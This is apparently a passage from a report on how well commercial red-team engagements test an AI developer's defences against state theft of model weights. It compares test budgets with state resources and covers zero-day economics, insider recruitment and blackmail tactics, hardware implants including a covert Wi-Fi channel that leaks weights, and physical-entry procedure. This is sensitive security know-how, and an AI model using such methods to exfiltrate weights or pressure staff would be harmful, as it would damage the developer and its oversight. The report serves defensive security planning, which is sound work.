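| **Deception.** Email only, with wording that the personnel department approves. No bribes, threats or job offers. | That staff would resist a phone call, a fake recruiter or a large sum of money. |
| **Premises.** No entry to offices or data centres. | That a visitor could not plant a device or leave with a disk. |
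| **Data.** No copying of files off company systems. | That anyone would notice the weights leaving. |
| **Hours.** Weekdays from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. | That anyone is watching at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. |
| **Stopping.** The test ends when defenders detect the testers or a live service slows down. | That a second attempt, by people who had learned from the first, would fail too. |
| **Notice.** The network administrators know the dates. | That the defenders would spot an attack they were not expecting. |

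Suppose the testers send an approved email to a researcher who has volunteered a laptop. The researcher opens the attachment, and the testers find a key on the laptop that seems to unlock the real training cluster. They may not try it because the cluster is on the exclusion list, so they note it for their report and go back to looking for administrator credentials, which they never get. Larkspur could then truthfully announce that a professional red team had failed to achieve its objective, even though the team had probably found a way to the weights.

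The agreement also excludes a great deal. Its clauses on third parties, premises, and bribes and job offers together forbid three of RAND's categories of attack (supply chain, physical and human intelligence), which contain 15 of its 38 attack vectors. The other clauses restrict many of the remaining 23. This count doesn't measure how likely a state is to use each vector, but it does show how far the test is from "a strong team tried everything".

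We can roughly estimate how much exclusions weaken the evidence from a clean result. In the earlier example, the starting estimate that a path exists was 70%, and the team would find nine in ten of the paths it was allowed to look for. If any path is as likely to run through a forbidden route as through a permitted one, the test has only a 45% chance of finding it. A clean result then lowers the estimate to 56%, compared with 19% if no routes were forbidden. The estimate stays higher still if the forbidden routes are more likely to be open than the permitted ones, as GitLab's laptops probably once were.

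### The case for exclusions, and how to make them cost less

Larkspur had good reasons to keep the agreement. Some of its clauses protect the testers from prosecution. Others prevent harm that is more certain than the attack the company fears, such as the immediate cost of a crashed training cluster. GitLab's team also depends on the goodwill of the people it deceives, and offers to meet them afterwards to reassure and thank them. Employees who thought that colleagues might follow them home or read their private messages would have good reason to resent the security team, and might be slower to report real trouble.

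Exclusions can make the permitted part of a test stronger, because the testers spend their limited time where the client most wants an answer. But they don't make the excluded routes safer, so even a sensible exclusion is a reason not to quote the result as proof of security against a state.

Some changes would require almost nothing from Larkspur. It could redefine the objective as testing whether someone with a researcher's laptop can read the weights. It could also let the testers check, with an engineer watching, whether a key they find opens the training cluster. Moving some of the work to nights would need a few volunteers on call.

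Including suppliers in a test takes more effort. Scarfone and colleagues call for every party to sign the test plan, which offers a basis for joint tests. Larkspur's testers could work up to the boundary with the cloud provider, and the provider's own red team could take over from there, with one contact at each company who can halt the exercise. The provider would still have to protect its other customers, so parts of its systems would probably stay off limits, and a small developer may have little power to make it agree. A client can sometimes learn about a supplier's weaknesses through its own research. In 2024 GitLab's red team researched a way to bypass Okta, a login service, and reported it to Okta.

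Volunteering partly solves the problem for laptops and other equipment that staff use every day, but volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues, which would make the company look safer than it is. Larkspur could reduce this bias by asking whole teams to take part, or by checking whether the volunteers' laptops have the same settings as everyone else's.

When testers may not attack a route, the client can inspect its defences instead. Scarfone and colleagues recommend combining tests with examinations of documents, settings and logs, which tend to be better at finding weaknesses in policy and configuration. Reviewers at Larkspur could list everyone with access to the weights without tricking or threatening anyone. They might find forty people who don't need that access, and removing it would leave a spy with forty fewer people to bribe. But Larkspur still wouldn't know whether any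 of the others would accept a bribe.

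## Comparing time, money and zero-days

Even under a contract with no exclusions, testers would have far fewer people, weeks and tools than a state has. Testing firms publish enough about their work for a rough comparison with the attacker that Thiergart and colleagues assume in their SL5 threat model.

### What a red-team engagement buys

*Red Team Assessment Pricing*, a guide from the American testing firm TrustedSec, gives early-2025 prices for clients with 100 to 1,000 employees. A focused assessment takes two to four weeks and costs $40,000 to $65,000. The longest engagement takes six to eight weeks and costs $75,000 to $100,000 or more. It imitates an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's name for skilled intruders, often from states, who stay in a network for a long time. Claranet's *Red and Purple Team Pricing* gives an average engagement length of three to four weeks. In *Putting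 the team in red team*, Lang and Elze (2022) ask clients whether they would prefer two consultants for three weeks or one for longer.

EU rules for designated financial firms are stricter and require at least 12 weeks of active attack, in the copy published by Springlex (2025). The team must have at least three people, including a leader with five years' experience, according to Copla's *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Requirements*.

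The table compares these figures with the SL5 threat model. It treats "years" as two years (104 weeks), the lowest reasonable reading.

| Measure | Test | State attacker | State's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, focused assessment (TrustedSec) | $40,000 to $65,000 | Up to $1 billion | Up to 15,000–25,000 times |
| Price, longest engagement (TrustedSec) | $75,000 to $100,000 or more | Up to $1 billion | Up to 10,000–13,000 times |
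| Length (TrustedSec) | 2 to 8 weeks | 104 weeks | 13–52 times |
| Average length (Claranet) | 3 to 4 weeks | 104 weeks | 26–35 times |
| Minimum length, EU financial tests (Springlex) | 12 weeks | 104 weeks | 9 times |
| Team (Lang and Elze) | 2 people | 1,000 people | 500 times |
| Minimum team, EU financial tests (Copla) | 3 people | 1,000 people | 333 times |
| Labour, two people for three weeks | 6 person-weeks | 104,000 person-weeks | 17,000 times |
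| Labour, both EU minimums | 36 person-weeks | 104,000 person-weeks | 2,900 times |

The leading AI developers are larger than TrustedSec's typical client and may well buy bigger tests, and some companies have their own year-round red teams. The $1 billion is also an upper limit. The gap is much smaller for a state's routine operations, which RAND's scale puts at 100 people working for a year with $10 million. Such an operation has about 100 times the budget of a $100,000 engagement and 144 times the labour of the EU minimum.

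How much a state gains from having 17,000 times the labour depends on how hard a path into the system is to find. Suppose a team finds a given path after an average of five person-weeks of searching, with the same chance of success each week. Two consultants working for three weeks would find it 70% of the time and the EU's minimum team almost always would, so the state's extra staff would hardly matter. If the path takes an average of 500 person-weeks to find, the consultants have about a 1% chance and the EU team 7%, while the state is practically certain to find it. If the EU team found nothing, a 70% estimate that such a path exists should fall only to 68%.

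### Five months inside a federal agency

One government test ran for much longer than the commercial ones. In July 2024 CISA, the US agency that helps to protect civilian government networks, published an account of a SILENTSHIELD assessment, a test it had run on a large federal organisation in 2023. The test lasted about eight months. For the first five, the team imitated a state attacker without telling the organisation's security staff, though a few trusted contacts knew. It spent the other three working with the defenders to improve their detection. Two years is only about five times as long as the covert phase.

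The team got in by two routes. The first was a web server with a known flaw that the organisation had failed to patch for three months. There they found an old backup file containing a scrambled password, which they cracked using a list of common passwords. They eventually took over that whole part of the network, which ran the Solaris operating system, but had no credentials for the office network, which ran Windows.

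While the testers looked for a way across, they sent malicious emails to employees who often dealt with the public, and one of them opened the attachment. On an open file share, the team found a list of passwords left by a former employee. Two of the accounts had powerful administrative rights and passwords that nobody had changed for over eight years. The team went on to control the whole Windows network, reach its most sensitive servers and enter partner organisations' networks. If the test had covered only the Solaris route, the testers might have reported that they could not break into the office network.

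CISA describes the team as undetected throughout the covert phase, but the organisation had seen parts of the attack. Its security software had quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first one delivered by email, but staff did not always review the alerts. Solaris administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour without the security centre knowing, while the testers watched them and reinstalled their tools elsewhere. One afternoon, a bug in a tool sent 8 gigabytes of traffic out of the network, and no system flagged it. The defenders were used to catching internal red teams that used particular methods, and this team's different methods got past nearly all their detection rules.

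The techniques that CISA lists do not include using a zero-day, entering a building, paying a bribe or altering hardware. They also do not include moving a large volume of data out of the network, which a thief of model weights would have to do. The team left the system logs intact so that defenders could reconstruct the attack afterwards, which a spy would not do. The organisation was weak enough that none of this extra effort was necessary, so the case can't show how long a well-defended AI company would hold out.

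### How attackers find, keep and lose zero-days

Prompt patching can close the kind of flaw that let CISA's team in. A zero-day lets an attacker get around that defence, but the attacker has to find or buy the flaw and then write an exploit, the code that uses it.

The best data on what happens after a flaw is found are old. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits that one group of developers collected between 2002 and 2016. The group took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit after finding a usable flaw. Exploits survived for an average of 6.9 years after the flaw's discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the group's stock.

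Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for this small overlap. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, or they may be very hard to find. Either would give a government a reason to keep secret the flaws it has found. If flaws are plentiful, fixing one also does little to protect the public, because an attacker can find another.

The figures come from a single group, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* called the dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an executive at Exodus, which sells exploits, said the average shelf life was closer to one year. The two estimates may be compatible, because the exploits that Ablon and Bogart's group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. A flaw that someone has already sold is probably known to more people.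 A later RAND study found that published flaws in IT infrastructure had lasted about three years on average, longer than those in other kinds of software.

More recent evidence suggests that secrecy has become harder to maintain. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, found that zero-day exploitation was becoming more difficult and expensive, and that different researchers were finding the same flaws more often. Governments can almost never be sure that a capability is theirs alone. AI is also shortening the useful life of flaws while helping attackers to find new ones, as Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?*

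A state can replace exploits as they stop working. To keep 50 working exploits, it would need about seven new ones a year if each lasted 6.9 years, and 50 a year if each lasted one year. The cost depends on the target. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiled brokers' public price lists in early 2026. One broker offered about $100,000 for an exploit that takes over a common brand of firewall, $500,000 for one that breaks out of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others), and $5 million to $7 million for one that takes over an iPhone without its owner touching anything. Fifty firewall exploits a year would therefore cost about $5 million, while RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020.

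These prices are advertised offers, which *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) does not count as confirmed sales. It gives more weight to a reported $900,000 payment to the security firm Azimuth in the San Bernardino iPhone case. The broker Operation Zero's $20 million offer for phone exploits was several times what rivals advertised at the time, according to SecurityWeek. Even the lower prices are beyond the budget of most tests. At the prices TrendAI lists, exploits for a firewall, a virtual machine and the Linux system beneath it would cost about $700,000, seven times the price of a $100,000 engagement. The testers would then have to describe the flaws in their report, and the client would presumably want the makers to fix them, so the exploits would be good for only one test. Clients usually find it cheaper to let testers act as if they had a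 zero-day.

States also get flaws without paying market prices. Chinese law gives the state first access to newly discovered flaws, and Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that the country probably has one of the world's largest reserves. In 2017, some experts estimated that the American government held about 200, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*.

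The number of zero-days an attacker has matters because defenders rely on layers. RAND argues that an attacker with 50 zero-days can defeat monitoring software and modest layering that would stop an attacker with two. Suppose a company has four layers, each of which takes a different zero-day to break, and any given zero-day has a 3% chance of working on a particular layer. An attacker with two zero-days cannot get through all four layers, while an attacker with 50 has a 78% chance of having one that works on any given layer and roughly a 37% chance of having one for each of the four.

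### Why "it would cost $500,000" misleads

Security teams often express the strength of a defence as the price of breaking it. They might say that attacking the company through its staff's web browsers would cost $500,000, the price of buying or developing the exploit. RAND objects that this is the wrong figure for a state. A state routinely develops such exploits and uses them many times, so it may already have spent the $500,000 by the time it considers a particular company. Its decision depends on the marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of one more attack.

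The marginal cost of using a zero-day includes the operators' time and the risk of exposing the exploit, which would lead the maker to fix the flaw. If an exploit would cost $500,000 to replace and each use has a 2% chance of exposing it, the expected loss is $10,000 per attack. A company that assumes each attack costs the state the full $500,000 overestimates this part of the state's cost fifty-fold.

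Some capabilities are even easier to reuse. RAND estimates that a state able to break a widely used encryption or login system could easily use that ability 10,000 times a year, though it would still limit its use to avoid discovery. A state may also have been inside a telephone network or a supplier for years before it takes an interest in an AI company.

The full cost does matter when a state has to build something new. A state can reuse an exploit for a popular browser against millions of targets, but an exploit for software that only one company uses works only against that company. An AI developer could therefore raise a state's marginal cost by putting an unusual barrier in front of its weights. However, RAND advises companies with basic security against home-made defences, because these are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones. An unusual barrier probably helps only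 if the company can examine it as thoroughly as a state would.

Exposure may not deter a state much either. TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and similar devices are cheap enough for states to use up. According to DeSombre Bernsen, China also keeps using its exploits after the flaws become public, while many targets have still not installed the fix. Even the full $500,000 would be a small price for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

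### What patience buys

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending its volunteer maintainer small, useful improvements. In 2022 other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor. The backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on some Linux systems through SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

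Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay and announced the discovery on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test and fast-updating versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who was behind it, though the patience and skill involved led many experts to suspect a state. The operation had taken more than two years, about as long as fifteen of TrustedSec's longest engagements in a row. It failed, so patience does not guarantee success, but no red team had found the backdoor before Freund looked into the slow logins.

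Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, according to a February 2024 report by American agencies and their allies. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Microsoft had described the group publicly in May 2023 and dated its activity to at least mid-2021. The group mostly used stolen accounts and tools already on the machines, so its activity looked like an ordinary administrator's. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt its victims' services in a future crisis, which gave it little reason to do anything noticeable before then.

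It is hard to say how typical such long stays are. RAND writes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, but it cites Ablon and Bogart, whose main figures measure how long flaws stay secret rather than how long intruders stay in a network.

A patient attacker can also wait for a mistake. Suppose a company makes a serious error about once a year, such as leaving an important server unpatched, and takes two weeks to correct it. An eight-week test has about a 17% chance of overlapping with such an error, compared with 87% for an attacker who watches for two years. An intruder who is already inside can also wait for something worth stealing. Someone who entered an AI company's office network in 2024 might have found no model worth the risk of discovery until 2026. A test that starts from outside and ends after eight weeks doesn't imitate that intruder, and may not detect one who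 is already there.

### Which gaps more money would close

A company could buy its testers much more time. Bulletproof's *Red Teaming G-Cloud Price List* (2024) gives a standard rate of £1,400 a day. If that pays for one tester, a team of three could work for 12 weeks for £252,000, and $10 million would pay for about 22 testers for a year. RAND's routine state operation has 100 people for the same money, but 22 is far closer to 100 than two is. Ten million dollars is a small fraction of what a leading model costs to train, so a company that says it is secure against routine state operations could afford to test that claim much harder than a typical engagement does.

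More money would also pay for original research. A large team with a year and a copy of the client's systems could look for its own zero-days in the software that protects the weights, instead of relying on known flaws. Buying exploits would be harder, because many brokers sell mainly to governments, and a company that bought one would have to decide whether to leave the software's other users exposed.

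Simulating the top-priority operation with 1,000 testers for two years would cost over $900 million at Bulletproof's rate, and there may not be 1,000 suitable people for hire. Even if there were, they would have only the private sector's knowledge, while the attackers in the SL5 threat model have skills years ahead of public knowledge. A company also can't buy a law that obliges researchers to report flaws to it first, or the access that an intelligence service has built up inside telephone networks and suppliers over decades.

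A testing firm also could not lawfully repeat the XZ operation at any price, because the backdoor would endanger everyone who installed the software. The firm could plant a harmless change in a private copy of the code and see whether the client's reviewers noticed it. That would test the reviewers, but it would not test whether a stranger could, over two years, earn the trust of a volunteer who has never heard of the client.

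## Recruited insiders and altered hardware

An intelligence service can recruit someone who works for its target, or alter equipment before the target receives it. Commercial testers almost never attempt either, and they couldn't use these methods even if the client spent more. A clean test result is therefore usually no evidence that the target could withstand them.

### Techniques that only states are likely to manage

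For each of its 38 attack vectors, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation by each class of attacker would succeed against an average technology company with only widely available security. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. The estimates also account for attackers who could carry out an operation but would consider it too costly or risky.

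RAND describes eight attack vectors that probably only OC4 or OC5 could manage. Nine rows of its table fit that description, or eight without military takeover, which is probably infeasible for OC4 too. RAND gives OC1 to OC3 at most a 20% chance of success with each of the nine.

| Attack vector | Chance for OC4 | Chance for OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an agent hired (candidate placement) | 40–60% | Over 80% |
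| Pressure through the organisation's investors or partners | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Armed break-in | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Reading secrets from power use, sound or stray signals | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Reconstructing a model from its answers | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| A deliberate backdoor in an access-control product | 20–40% | 20–40% |
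| Military takeover | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

This list omits bribery, extortion and tampering with equipment that the company buys because criminals can do these things too. RAND estimates that the most capable OC3 attackers have a 60–80% chance of succeeding at each. Testers are not allowed to offer real bribes, so hiring more skilled testers would not make a passed test better evidence of security against bribery.

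The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence (spying through people) as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. They were judging the theft of research ideas, which an employee can give away in a conversation. An employee can't pass on terabytes of weights that way, but could reveal who has access to them and how the company protects them.

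### How intelligence services recruit insiders

Nevo told 80,000 Hours that recruiters usually build a story around what an engineer already believes. A company that trusts its staff may instead picture a stranger offering a fortune to betray those beliefs. An engineer who thinks AI companies are too secretive might meet a "journalist" who wants to check what a model can do, while one who thinks AI is moving too fast might meet a "campaigner" who wants to slow it down. RAND adds that the recruiter need not reveal which country is behind the approach, and that the target may not recognise a bribe, which could be presented as payment for trying out a new product.

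Intelligence services can sometimes recruit insiders without lying to them. Ana Montes had a clerical job at the US Department of Justice and spoke openly against American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and contacted her. She became an analyst in the American intelligence community and passed secrets to Cuba from 1985 to 2001.

Extortion works even on loyal employees. A state can threaten to jail or hurt someone's relatives, and RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. A recruiter can also create blackmail material on someone who has nothing to hide. The recruiter asks the employee to copy one unimportant file as a favour, then reveals that the favour was for a foreign spy agency, which will report the employee unless they hand over more files.

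In candidate placement, a state trains a promising person, who then applies for a job. The new hire is loyal to the state from the first day, so the state does not need to turn an existing employee. This is expensive, but many companies look for similar qualifications, so a state can use people it trained long before it chose a particular target. The Soviet Union recruited Kim Philby before he joined British intelligence, where he rose to a senior position.

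A state can also pressure the organisation as a whole. It might invest through an innocent-looking fund and later use its stake to demand access, or an investor might promote a partnership that requires the company to install the partner's software. RAND notes that the company may never realise what has happened.

### Cases from Natanz to Google

Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. RAND relays a 2019 Yahoo News report that the operation set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant with a USB drive. According to Yahoo News, he was an Iranian engineer whom the Dutch intelligence service had recruited at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. His first front company failed to get him in, but with the second he visited several times and collected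 details of the plant's systems that helped the programmers tailor their code. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* instead identified the recruit as a Dutch engineer working in Dubai. In both accounts, a spy service reached the isolated machines through a person with a plausible reason to be there.

North Korea places people in foreign companies on a much larger scale. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities, and accomplices in the United States keep the company laptops in their homes so the workers appear to be in the country. In July 2025 an American court sentenced one accomplice in Arizona to eight and a half years in prison. She had helped workers get jobs at more than 300 companies, and the scheme brought in over $17 million.

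KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff to spot deception, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired one of these workers after four video interviews and a background check. It noticed the problem when the new employee's laptop started loading malicious software. The scheme's main aim seems to be earning wages, but American prosecutors have also described a worker who took export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

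In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had worked there under his own name, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He took more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres by copying text into a notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Prosecutors argued that he meant to benefit China, not that a spy agency had recruited him. His method would not have worked for terabytes of model weights, but he kept it up for about a year at a company with one of the most respected security teams in the world.

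### Fifty people, each 98% trustworthy

Nevo offers a simple estimate of how the risk of a leak grows with the number of insiders. Suppose an AI company gives 50 people full access to its model weights and is 98% confident that any given person would not leak them. If their choices are independent, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 64%.

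The result depends heavily on both the number of people with access and how confident the company is in each one. Cutting access from 50 people to 10 would raise the chance of no leak from 36% to 82%. In 2024 Nevo said that even the AI companies that took security most seriously gave hundreds of people access. If 300 people had access, a company could be 99.9% sure that each one wouldn't leak and still face a 26% chance of a leak.

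The 98% is a guess, and Nevo called the estimate simplistic. It does not specify a time period, and employees' choices are probably not independent, because the same recruitment campaign may reach many of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state runs a serious campaign against the company, and a 20% chance that any given employee would give in to it. Each employee is still 98% trustworthy overall, but the chance nobody leaks is now about 90%.

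That figure is mostly the chance that no state tries, which is why it looks so much better than 36%. If a state does run the campaign, the chance that all 50 people hold out is about 1 in 70,000. A company that claims it could withstand a state needs to consider the second figure.

Companies can change these odds without knowing who is trustworthy. If copying the weights always took two people, a recruiter would need at least two willing people among Nevo's 50. The chance of that is 26%, compared with 64% for at least one. The two would also have to find each other, though a recruiter who had approached both could introduce them. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people for critical operations on the most sensitive models, and two people in any area that houses those models. They also want deeper background checks for staff with more access, but call private vetting "inherently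 limited" and think companies may need help from governments.

### What testers can do without recruiting anyone

Testers cannot reproduce a real recruitment, even apart from the legal and ethical problems with bribes and threats. They cannot jail an employee's brother to coerce the employee, and a six-week contract is too short to build a friendship that gradually leads to espionage.

Testers would also struggle to find an employee they could recruit. Suppose four of a company's 200 employees would accept a suitable offer. Testers who approached ten employees at random would have only a 19% chance of including any of the four, and they might need a different story for each person they approached. A spy service can spend a year looking for debts, grievances and relatives abroad before it approaches anyone.

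Clients can test parts of the problem instead, most commonly by giving testers an ordinary employee's account and laptop and seeing how far they get. This measures what a traitor could reach and whether anyone would notice, but not how likely anyone is to become a traitor. At Google, such a test could have shown whether the monitoring would catch someone pasting confidential text into notes and uploading it. The test may also understate the damage a traitor could do, because a real employee knows where things are and can ask a colleague for help without arousing suspicion. A client could partly correct for this by asking a trusted engineer to play the traitor alongside the testers.

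Integrity tests come closer to recruitment. Some police forces use them to catch dishonest officers, such as by having someone hand in a wallet full of cash. An AI company could have a stranger offer staff money for an internal document. If 20 randomly chosen employees all refused, the 95% upper bound on the share who would accept the same offer would still be about 14%. The test would also not show how employees would respond to a threat, or to an appeal to a cause they believed in. And the company would have to decide what to do about anyone who accepted, who might otherwise never have done anything wrong.

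Reporting drills are less intrusive and probably more useful. A tester poses as a consultant who offers employees generous fees to chat about their work, and the company measures how many report the approach and how quickly. Nevo says there is a lot of evidence that colleagues usually suspect an insider, so whether they report it is critical. If a spy has to approach ten people and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, the company will hear about at least one approach 97% of the time. At 5% each, that falls to 40%. But the drill only measures how people react to an approach that looks odd, and a skilled recruiter's first few meetings may not look odd.

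Hiring is easier to test. A tester can apply for a remote job under an invented identity, with a few managers' knowledge, and see which check exposes it. A company that passes is probably better protected against North Korean IT workers, but it has learned little about whether it would catch a well-qualified applicant who uses a real name and has a real degree, as Philby did.

A company can also depend less on its engineers' loyalty by limiting how fast data can leave. Nevo suggests that researchers who need to run their own code on the weights could do so through a system that releases only about 100 bits of output per second. At that rate, extracting one terabyte would take roughly 2,500 years. Testers can't find out whether an engineer would take a bribe, but they can try to get data past the limit. If they fail, the company has some evidence that a bribed engineer using the same method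 would also fail.

### How states alter hardware

Besides interdicting a particular customer's order, states can use supplier compromise, working through the company that makes or sells the equipment, with or without its knowledge.

The best-known account of interdiction is a 2010 internal document from the US National Security Agency, which Edward Snowden leaked and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. It describes agency staff intercepting shipments of servers and routers, taking them to a secret location, installing implants, repackaging the devices and sending them on. A photograph shows staff opening a box with the logo of Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. In one case, the implant first contacted the agency several months after installation.

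A compromised supplier can expose many customers at once. RAND gives the example of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought. Dozens of countries used its machines to send secret messages, and the two agencies could read classified information in those messages for decades. A customer who tested a new machine would have found that it encrypted messages as advertised.

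A more recent case relied on the same access for a different purpose. In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded. Israel had hidden explosives in the batteries and sold the pagers through front companies. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners without setting off an alarm. According to the *Washington Post*, Israel had also sold the group booby-trapped walkie-talkies from 2015, and for nine years used them only to listen in.

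AI data centres buy many products besides AI chips that an attacker might alter. RAND's list includes wiring, printers, security keys and USB devices, and RAND mentions that thieves got into the American retailer Target through its heating and cooling system. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

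Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, showed that a small hardware change can leak a model's weights. They added a circuit to a radio device, raising the device's use of its available logic only from 31% to 32%. The circuit hid one byte of the weights in the opening signal of each Wi-Fi transmission, and a nearby receiver collected the bytes while the device went on communicating normally. Over a good connection, the largest of their four models leaked within two hours.

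Their models were tiny, and the prototype left out the AI chip because the board had no room for it. The same method would be far too slow to steal the weights of a leading model. At 10,000 transmissions a second, sending one terabyte would take more than three years, and data-centre hardware often lacks the radio the method needs. However, a 256-bit encryption key would take just 32 transmissions, and a state that had already copied the encrypted weights by another route would need only the key.

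### What inspections and planted components can show

A red team that spends a few weeks attacking a network cannot realistically test this route. States alter equipment in factories and warehouses, often months before the testers arrive, and the client usually has no right to authorise a test there. If the client's routers already contain an implant, the testers may attack the network around it without noticing. An implant that stays silent for several months, as the NSA's did, would give them no sign that it was there. Barbaza and colleagues' circuit leaked continuously, but they point out that a designer could make one that leaks only after a particular input.

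Inspection is a better way to detect altered hardware. Thiergart and colleagues call for buyers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to verify that the security features work. They also recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical components, before first use and periodically afterwards. The functional checks would catch a chip that accepts unauthorised code, but they would miss a hidden addition that leaves every advertised feature working.

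Inspecting a sample of chips may not reveal tampering. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical AI developer, buys 10,000 AI chips, a state has altered five of them, and Larkspur inspects 500. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is about 23%. If inspectors recognise an altered chip half the time, the chance of discovery falls to 12%. If the state alters the design itself, all 10,000 chips are altered, so the sample is certain to include altered chips, but the inspectors may have no clean one to compare them with. With Barbaza and colleagues' device, an inspector who did not know that the right answer was 31% could not tell that 32% was wrong.

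Larkspur can test its inspectors by planting altered components. A trusted engineer could make harmless changes to ten network cards, such as adding a chip, replacing the built-in software or resealing the packaging, and slip the cards into ordinary deliveries. If the inspectors find every broken seal but none of the added chips, Larkspur knows which check to improve. After installation, a card could try to send a signal out of the building, to show whether network monitoring catches what the inspectors missed. The results apply only to alterations that Larkspur's engineer can make, and a state with its own chip designers can presumably hide its work better.

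The design of the data centre can make inspection much more effective. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave the area holding the weights. They also want two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, so that altering one device is not enough to expose the traffic. The limiters then become an obvious thing for a state to alter, but there are far fewer of them than chips to check. If Larkspur has 20 limiters, it can inspect every one. Inspectors who recognise half of all alterations would then have a 50% chance of catching a single altered limiter, compared with 2.5% for a single altered chip among the 10,000.

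## Physical entry and close access: what testers may do and what states do

A state that failed to alter a company's equipment before delivery can still try to reach it afterwards, by entering the building or by getting close enough to pick up the equipment's signals. Testers can lawfully try to enter the building, within limits, but they can rarely try to intercept signals from nearby. Intelligence services often prefer interception because it doesn't require anyone to enter the building.

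### How a lawful physical test works

Suppose Larkspur wants to know whether a stranger could enter its offices at night and reach a computer connected to the training cluster. A careful testing firm would proceed roughly like this:

1. The testers survey the site from public places and study the floor plans. They note the doors, cameras and guards' shift changes, and who else uses the building.
2. Larkspur's lawyers find out who has rights over each part of the building and get written permission from all of them. This may include the landlord and the other tenants who share the lobby.
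3. Larkspur names emergency contacts who know about the test and will answer the phone at 3 a.m.
4. Each tester carries a signed authorisation letter with the dates, addresses, permitted methods and contacts' numbers. A burglar could forge such a letter, so a sensible guard rings a number from the company's own directory.
5. The testers try to get in, perhaps by following an employee through a door or opening a lock, and record what they do.
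6. Either side can halt the test with an agreed word or a call to a contact. Testers who meet guards or police drop any pretence at once and keep their hands visible.
7. The testers remove anything they planted and report which entrances they tried, how far they got and how long anyone took to respond.

The document in step 4, which testers call a "get out of jail free" letter, is only evidence that somebody gave permission. It is worthless if that person had no right to give it.

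### The arrests at the Dallas County Courthouse

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the contract was worth $75,000 and named three buildings, including the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. The most detailed account of what followed is *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, by the two testers, DeMercurio and Wynn (2026). It is one side's court filing, though much of it relies on police body-camera footage.

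The client did not want local police to know about the test in advance. At first this caused no trouble. A state trooper came across Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn in the Judicial Branch Building, checked their authorisation and let them carry on, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). At another courthouse they plugged a small device into a network switch for remote access. They told Higgins, an editor at the news site Dark Reading, that courthouse staff learned of the device only after the arrests.

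Shortly after midnight on 11 September, the testers found an unlatched door at the Dallas County Courthouse. They closed it so that it locked, then opened it with a notched plastic cutting board and went in. When the alarm sounded, they stayed to see whether anyone would come. The first police officer arrived at about 12:31 a.m. The testers came downstairs with their hands raised and handed over their letter. A sergeant rang one of the court officials it listed, who said he thought the letter covered the situation. At 12:54 a deputy told the two men they could go, but they stayed to chat with the officers, who wanted to hear stories about the job.

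Two minutes later Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. He told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not to the courts, and by 1:04 his deputies had arrested them. They spent about 20 hours in jail on charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools. A magistrate raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said that nobody had told her who had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known. The county attorney reduced the charges to trespass in October and dropped them on 30 January 2020.

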